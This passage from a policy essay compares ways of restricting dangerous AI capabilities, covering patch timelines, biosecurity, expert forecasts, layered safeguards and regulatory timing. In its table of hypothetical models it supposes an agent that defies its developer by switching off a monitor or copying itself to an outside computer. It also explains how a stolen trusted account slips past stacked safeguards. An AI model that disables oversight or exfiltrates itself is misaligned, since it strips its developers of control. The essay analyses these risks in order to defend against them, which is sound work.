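| 8 months | 84% | 37% | 21% |
| 12 months | 94% | 50% | 29% |

Speeding up repairs from 24 months to 3 achieves far more here than doubling the lag from six months to twelve.

The model assumes that defenders start on the first day and work at a steady rate, that nobody writes new flawed software in the meantime, that every weakness is equally dangerous, and that attackers can do nothing before the lag ends. In practice, defenders often start late. The organisations that joined Glasswing in June had about three months, not five, before the GLM-5.3 weights came out.

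A fix should also count only once users have installed it. Mythos Preview can turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working exploit in hours instead of weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six Firefox releases from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users, at roughly $1,000 each.

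Glasswing gives a rough idea of h for open source software. After a little over five months, known patches covered at most about 40% of the flaws reported by late May. That implies an h of at least seven months, so maintainers would fix less than half of the flaws during a six-month lag. Large companies that repair their own software do much better.

The percentages also overstate how safe defenders are, because an attacker may need only one flaw. If a network has ten serious flaws, each with a 75% chance of being fixed within a six-month lag, the chance that all ten are fixed in time is 0.75^10, or about 6%. With a 12-month lag and the same rate of repair, it is about 52%, so the second six months add far more protection than the first.

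### Why biology is different

A model that finds a software flaw can also help repair it, and the software company can send the fix to a billion devices overnight. Defences against viruses take longer to deploy. A vaccine needs a known virus to target, then trials, factories and people willing to take it. Better ventilation and stockpiles of masks would help against many viruses, but countries take years to pay for them and put them in place. An h of 24 months may be optimistic here, and at that rate defenders would need four years to close 75% of the gaps.

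Some biological defences are faster to put in place. A government could require companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers and the sequences they request, and a head start of several months could help a lot with that. The lag in biology may also differ from the lag in hacking, since UK AISI warns that its results don't cover other abilities. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with, so an open model that did catch up might refuse few dangerous requests.

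### Using the time to adapt

Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, argue that society should prepare for dangerous abilities to spread, because restrictions get harder to maintain as more developers catch up. They divide the preparations into those that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage. For a hospital facing ransomware, these could be, respectively, a law that makes ransoms harder to collect, faster patching, and backups that staff have practised restoring.

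The plan also looks weakest at the hospital. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI points out in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware crew can. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, is more hopeful and says a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. He has a point about defences that spread as software, but a better patch for a new computer doesn't help a hospital that can't afford to replace the old one running its scanner.

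Critics object that if nobody prepares, a delay only moves the same attacks to a later date. That is mostly fair, although six months without those attacks still spares some victims, and a vaccine or a better safeguard may arrive in the meantime for unrelated reasons. The delay also keeps the model from honest users. A developer or government that asks them to wait should be able to name the repairs it expects to finish, who will pay for them, and what it will do if a rival's weights come out first.

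## How can the options be compared?

How the options rank depends on which danger someone wants to reduce and what they are willing to give up to reduce it. For example, six extra months can give a large software company time to fix most of the known flaws in its products, but they help much less when a country needs a vaccine against a virus nobody has seen yet.

### Seven criteria

A comparison should start with whether each option addresses the threat at all. Identity checks can keep a criminal from using a hacking model, but they don't stop an AI agent from breaking into another company's computers on its own.

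Reversibility matters because a decision can turn out to be too strict or too permissive. A provider can lift a mistaken restriction on a hosted model within a day, but nobody can take back published weights. Harm can also be irreversible, as with deaths or interference in an election, and Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) argue in *Mapping AI Policy* that prevention is more valuable in such cases. But prevention requires someone to predict the harm, and a rule based on a poor prediction can block a lot of harmless activity. Responding after the fact avoids that problem, but victims are harmed first, and those who can't afford a lawyer may never be compensated.

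Options also differ in speed. A classifier blocks an answer within moments, open source maintainers take about two weeks to patch a serious flaw, and a legislature can take years to pass a law. Slow options can still work against harms that build slowly, such as those from a biased lending system, but a cyberattack on a power grid may be over before a regulator hears of it.

The burden on legitimate users includes the work an option prevents them from doing. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 widely, while Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to its partners. Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* recounts that David Sacks praised OpenAI for offering its model widely and suggested that defenders had not had such a model to work with before.

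Privacy often conflicts with that criterion. Curl and Rozenshtein observe that controls tend to be blunter the further they are from the user. A chip seller can't tell whether a laboratory will use the chips to study vaccines or weapons. A model provider can judge this much better, and can block dangerous requests while answering the rest, but it has to read the laboratory's requests to do so.

The options also differ in who has to cooperate. A developer can add a classifier on its own, but a cap on training needs every leading developer to agree, and fails if an important one refuses.

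The last criterion is how much power an option gives to whoever applies it. Officials can use model reviews and export controls for safety, or to discipline a company they dislike. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* links this concern to the public clash over military use of Claude. Curl and Rozenshtein add that keeping an ability away from bad actors often requires a central authority. Encouraging open weights spreads power more widely but makes it harder to restrain attackers and enforce rules. Curl and Rozenshtein recommend strengthening defences where possible and restricting access where no defence exists, as with nuclear weapons.

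### What expert surveys have found

Much of the research doesn't compare options. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) sorts measures into categories but doesn't assess how well they work, what they cost or how they affect one another. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts how severe various risks were, who was vulnerable and who should take responsibility, but not which measures would work.

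*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a Delphi study for RAND. In January and February 2025, 24 experts based in the United States rated 11 categories of law and policy over several rounds, and could revise their answers each time. They rated incentives to discover and disclose risks as most promising, along with voluntary safety standards, and rated mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on particular actors lowest. The experts had little enthusiasm for most of the categories, and grew more sceptical about feasibility over the rounds.

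In a 2024 survey, 76 specialists had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about audits. They put outside audits before release among the most effective of 27 measures, together with risk assessments before release and the sharing of incident reports. Both results can be right, because an audit can be very effective and still have little chance in Congress. The specialists in the 2024 survey judged whether a measure would reduce risk and was technically feasible, while the RAND study covered legal measures that somebody would have to adopt.

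Political feasibility also changes quickly. The RAND participants thought comprehensive federal measures were unlikely within five to ten years. About sixteen months later, the US government had set up a review of new AI models and forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its models. Neither step was comprehensive, so the forecast may still prove correct, but ratings from early 2025 are a poor guide to what a government might do now.

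Surveys that ask for numbers allow a closer comparison. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. So did 22 generalists with strong forecasting records, known as superforecasters. The experts' median answers were:

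| Scenario | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with closed weights, protection against jailbreaks and mandatory screening by companies that make DNA | 0.4% |

By these estimates, the measures would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk, since (1.25 − 0.4) / (1.25 − 0.3) ≈ 0.89. The 0.4% figure is for all the measures together, so it doesn't show how much DNA screening alone would reduce the risk.

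### How far to trust the ratings

Researchers have checked a few of these experts' beliefs against events. Most participants in the biosecurity survey did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

In a laboratory trial, forecasters erred in the other direction, overestimating how many novices would succeed with help from models. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in rebuilding a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models from mid-2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compared the results with predictions from 77 people. The median prediction was that 27% of the group with models would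 complete all three core tasks. Only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of the group without models, a difference that could easily be chance. Virologists were the least accurate, with a median prediction of 40%, while the superforecasters' median was 16%.

The experts had therefore underestimated how soon AI would pass a difficult test and overestimated how much the models of 2025 would help a beginner in a laboratory. Neither mistake would have been obvious from how confident the experts sounded. The trial doesn't show how much the far stronger models of late 2026 would help.

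Experts also disagree widely about the size of the risk. Before seeing the trial's results, a quarter of Parry and colleagues' respondents put the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more. The expected benefit of a measure that halves the risk is 200 times as large at 1% as at 0.005%.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) found that nine cybersecurity experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage from an attack, than about probabilities. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 1, while an estimate of damage has no upper limit. The experts' estimates also diverged more as the tasks that AI could perform got harder, so they were least reliable for the most capable models.

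Expert ratings can still show where specialists agree, which assumptions drive their conclusions, and which proposals they think would be unworkable, but they can't show that a measure works. Parry and colleagues found that forecasts moved much closer together after people saw the trial's results and one another's estimates, so more experiments might settle some of the disagreements.

### Measuring the effect of access

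An evaluator could test the same model under several kinds of access and compare the results. Kembery and colleagues proposed this in 2024, when they found that most work on access relied on theoretical risks and benefits. They wanted evaluators to measure how well a model performs dangerous tasks under each kind of access, how easily people can jailbreak it, and how much more an expert can get out of it than a beginner.

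Such tests would have to look for harms from both granting and refusing access. Kembery and colleagues suggest that showing users a model's internal reasoning could make the model easier to jailbreak. Refusing to let people fine-tune a model could be especially hard on speakers of languages that it handles badly. It could also delay safety research, which often needs deeper access than a chat window provides.

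Developers have published few comparisons of this kind. In one, from August, OpenAI compared GPT-5.6 Sol with and without its outer guardrails and found that training accounted for most of the blocking of advanced hacking requests.

A trial like Active Site's could measure the effect on people by adding a third group whose models keep their normal safeguards. If novices using models without safeguards succeeded much more often than this group, that would be direct evidence of what the safeguards prevent. But at success rates of around 5%, the trial would need far more than 153 people to detect a difference, and eight weeks of laboratory work per person is expensive.

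### Three hypothetical models

Suppose a developer has built three models. One finds software flaws and writes exploits for them. Another can help design pathogens. The third is an agent that may act against its developer's wishes, for instance by switching off a monitor or copying itself to an outside computer. The table shows how the evidence on each option applies to these three cases, assuming the weights stay private unless otherwise noted.

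| Option | Model that finds flaws | Model that helps design pathogens | Agent that may defy its developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Helps, but outside defenders go without the model | Helps | Does nothing, because the agent already works inside the company |
| Staged release | Helps if defenders use the time to patch | Helps a little; many defences take years | Helps a little; a small trial may expose bad behaviour |
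| Trusted access | Helps | Helps, but purpose is hard to verify | Does nothing |
| Refusal training and classifiers | Help, but also block some defenders | Help a great deal; few people need the riskiest answers | Help little; most look for dangerous requests from users |
| Usage monitoring | Helps, often only after the first victims | Helps if it catches the user early | Helps if it covers internal use and can stop the agent |
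| Isolation and review before internal use | Prevent accidents during tests | Do almost nothing about misuse by customers | Help most |
| US government review in its 2026 form | Helps | Does nothing unless the model is also good at hacking | Helps little; internal use comes earlier |
| Withdrawal of a hosted model | Stops attackers and defenders alike | Stops new answers, but users keep the old ones | Helps if it also ends internal use and no copy has escaped |
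| Filtering of training data | Does more harm than good, by making the model worse at programming | Helps, even after publication of the weights | Does nothing |
| Controls on chips | Help little; one attack needs few chips | Help little, for the same reason | Help a little, by limiting how many copies can run |
| Defences outside the model | Patches help a great deal | DNA screening helps; vaccines are slow | Secure computers limit the damage |

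For the model that finds software flaws, the harm to legitimate users from restricting access deserves the most weight, because those users include the people who would fix the flaws. A sensible plan gives defenders early access and pays for patching. Keeping the model secret permanently would be a poor choice, because a rival may release a similar one within months.

The pathogen model could cause harm so large and so hard to reverse that a developer can justify many more false alarms. A student who gets a worse answer to a question about toxins loses little by comparison. The developer also has a strong reason not to publish the weights unless filtering has removed the dangerous knowledge and outside testers have failed to restore it.

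The agent is a different problem because its users may be entirely honest. Most of the public argument about release doesn't apply to it. The useful controls are on its internal use, mainly isolation and live monitoring. These measures place no burden on customers and intrude little on private data, since the developer is monitoring its own systems. But they leave the developer to police itself, so outsiders need some way to check that it does.

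A real frontier model may be all three. A provider can handle the misuse risks separately, as Anthropic does when it lifts the cyber safeguards for a partner but keeps the biology safeguards in place. An agent's willingness to defy instructions can't be handled separately because it could affect any task.

### How options combine

No row in the table is enough alone, so developers use several options together. Suppose an attack has to get past an identity check, a classifier and a monitoring team, and each misses 10% of attacks. If their mistakes are unrelated, the share that gets past all three is

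0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

If the attacker has stolen a vetted security tester's account, that one theft makes all three layers miss the attack. The identity check passes the account because the tester is real. The classifier allows exploits because the provider has loosened it for testers, and the monitoring team sees work that looks normal for that account.

Even a small number of such attacks can dominate the result. If a share s of attacks uses a route that defeats every layer, and n layers each miss 10% of the rest, the total share missed is

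s + (1 − s) × 0.1ⁿ.

| Attacks that defeat every layer | Layers | Total missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0.1% |
| 2% | 3 | 2.1% |
| 2% | 4 | 2.0% |
| 1% | 3 | 1.1% |

Halving the shared weakness nearly halves the failures here, while adding a fourth layer barely reduces them. For trusted access, a hardware security key on each account therefore helps more than another classifier that relies on the security of the same accounts.

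Attackers can also try again. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999^1000). A provider that closes an account after a few blocked attempts makes this much harder, although the attacker may have other accounts.

Some options reduce the drawbacks of others. If security professionals can apply for looser safeguards, a provider can be stricter with everyone else without hindering defenders as much. Other options depend on each other completely. The experts in the biosecurity survey assumed closed weights alongside protection against jailbreaks, which makes sense because that protection is easy to remove from published weights. DNA screening would still work after the weights were public, so it is a valuable addition to measures that would all fail in that case.

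### Acting early or preparing to act

Governments have to choose among these options before the evidence is complete. Some researchers want them to restrict dangerous development early, while others want them to build expertise first so they can intervene well later.

The case for acting early is strongest when harm spreads. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that in closely connected systems the harm from delay often multiplies, while the burden of early safeguards grows by steady increments. If the damage from a fault doubles every month, it is 64 times as large after six months, while six months of extra testing costs only six times as much as one month.

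Early restrictions can also cause harm that grows over time. Winter and Bullock (2026) give the example of nuclear power in *Radical Optionality*. They think regulation made it uncompetitive, and that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution that nuclear plants could have prevented.

Winter and Bullock think governments should avoid heavy regulation for now while preparing to regulate well. They make four assumptions. First, AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did may arrive within ten years. Second, nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it. Third, its military importance will make some government oversight unavoidable. Fourth, building the capacity for that oversight takes years, so governments need to start before such AI exists.

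They reject leaving everything to the market, since hardly anyone would let private buyers purchase nuclear weapons. They also doubt that governments can write detailed rules in advance. For example, California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind R1, a leading model of its time.

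Their programme includes confidential reports to government, public disclosure by developers, outside audits, whistleblower protection and better security for model weights. It also includes hiring many more experts. They would spend almost unlimited public money on this, arguing that even a 5% chance of improving such a large transition would justify the cost. They leave out broader emergency powers because a government could use them against its opponents.

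Supporters of early action would accept much of this. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that postponing transparency rules for lack of evidence is counterproductive, because those rules help produce the evidence. The dispute is over restrictions that bind developers before anyone has shown serious harm.

Libertarian critics object that a government with more capacity to regulate will find reasons to use it. Winter and Bullock concede the danger and rely on oversight by elected officials, which in the United States means Congress and the White House. That answer looks weaker now that the White House has decided, in August, to keep its review framework secret. A reader commenting on Bullock (2026), a shorter version of the argument, adds that experts are hard to recruit and keep in agencies that answer directly to the president.

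Critics who want early restrictions complain instead that the plan has no trigger for binding rules. Winter and Bullock say such rules could become necessary once powerful AI is imminent and dire risks are appearing, but they don't specify what evidence would be enough. Another reader of Bullock's article calls this the harder problem. Bullock accepts that his approach doesn't go far enough for anyone confident that strict rules would do more good than harm, but thinks they should still prefer it to doing nothing.

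The economics paper *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a compromise. In its model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology that it can't later scale back. People learn about the dangers partly by using the technology and partly by waiting. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, but it gains more from success, or suffers less from failure, than society does.

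The regulator's best policy in this model is a moving ceiling. At each time t, the company may choose any scale ℓₜ up to a limit Lₜ without paying anything, but may not exceed that limit. The regulator sets each new limit using what it has learned by then. For example, it might allow 1,000 users in the first month and 10,000 in the second, but keep the limit at 1,000 if something goes wrong.

Under their model's assumptions, Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy guarantees society a better worst-case result than the moving ceiling, whatever the company privately knows and however strongly it favours expansion. If a company that favours expansion still chooses to expand more slowly than the ceiling allows, it probably has a good reason, and society benefits from its caution. If the number of possible scales is finite, the moving ceiling is also the only policy that both offers this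 guarantee and gives the regulator no reason to abandon it later.

The model leaves out foreign rivals, who may ignore the ceiling. It also assumes that the regulator can measure scale and weigh the benefits against the harms. That takes the kind of expertise Winter and Bullock want governments to build, so preparing and acting early conflict less than they seem to.

How long a government can safely prepare depends on how the model is released. While a model is hosted, officials can gather evidence and intervene later, though they can't undo harm. Publishing the weights removes most options for later intervention, so a government that wants to keep those options has to set its conditions before publication.
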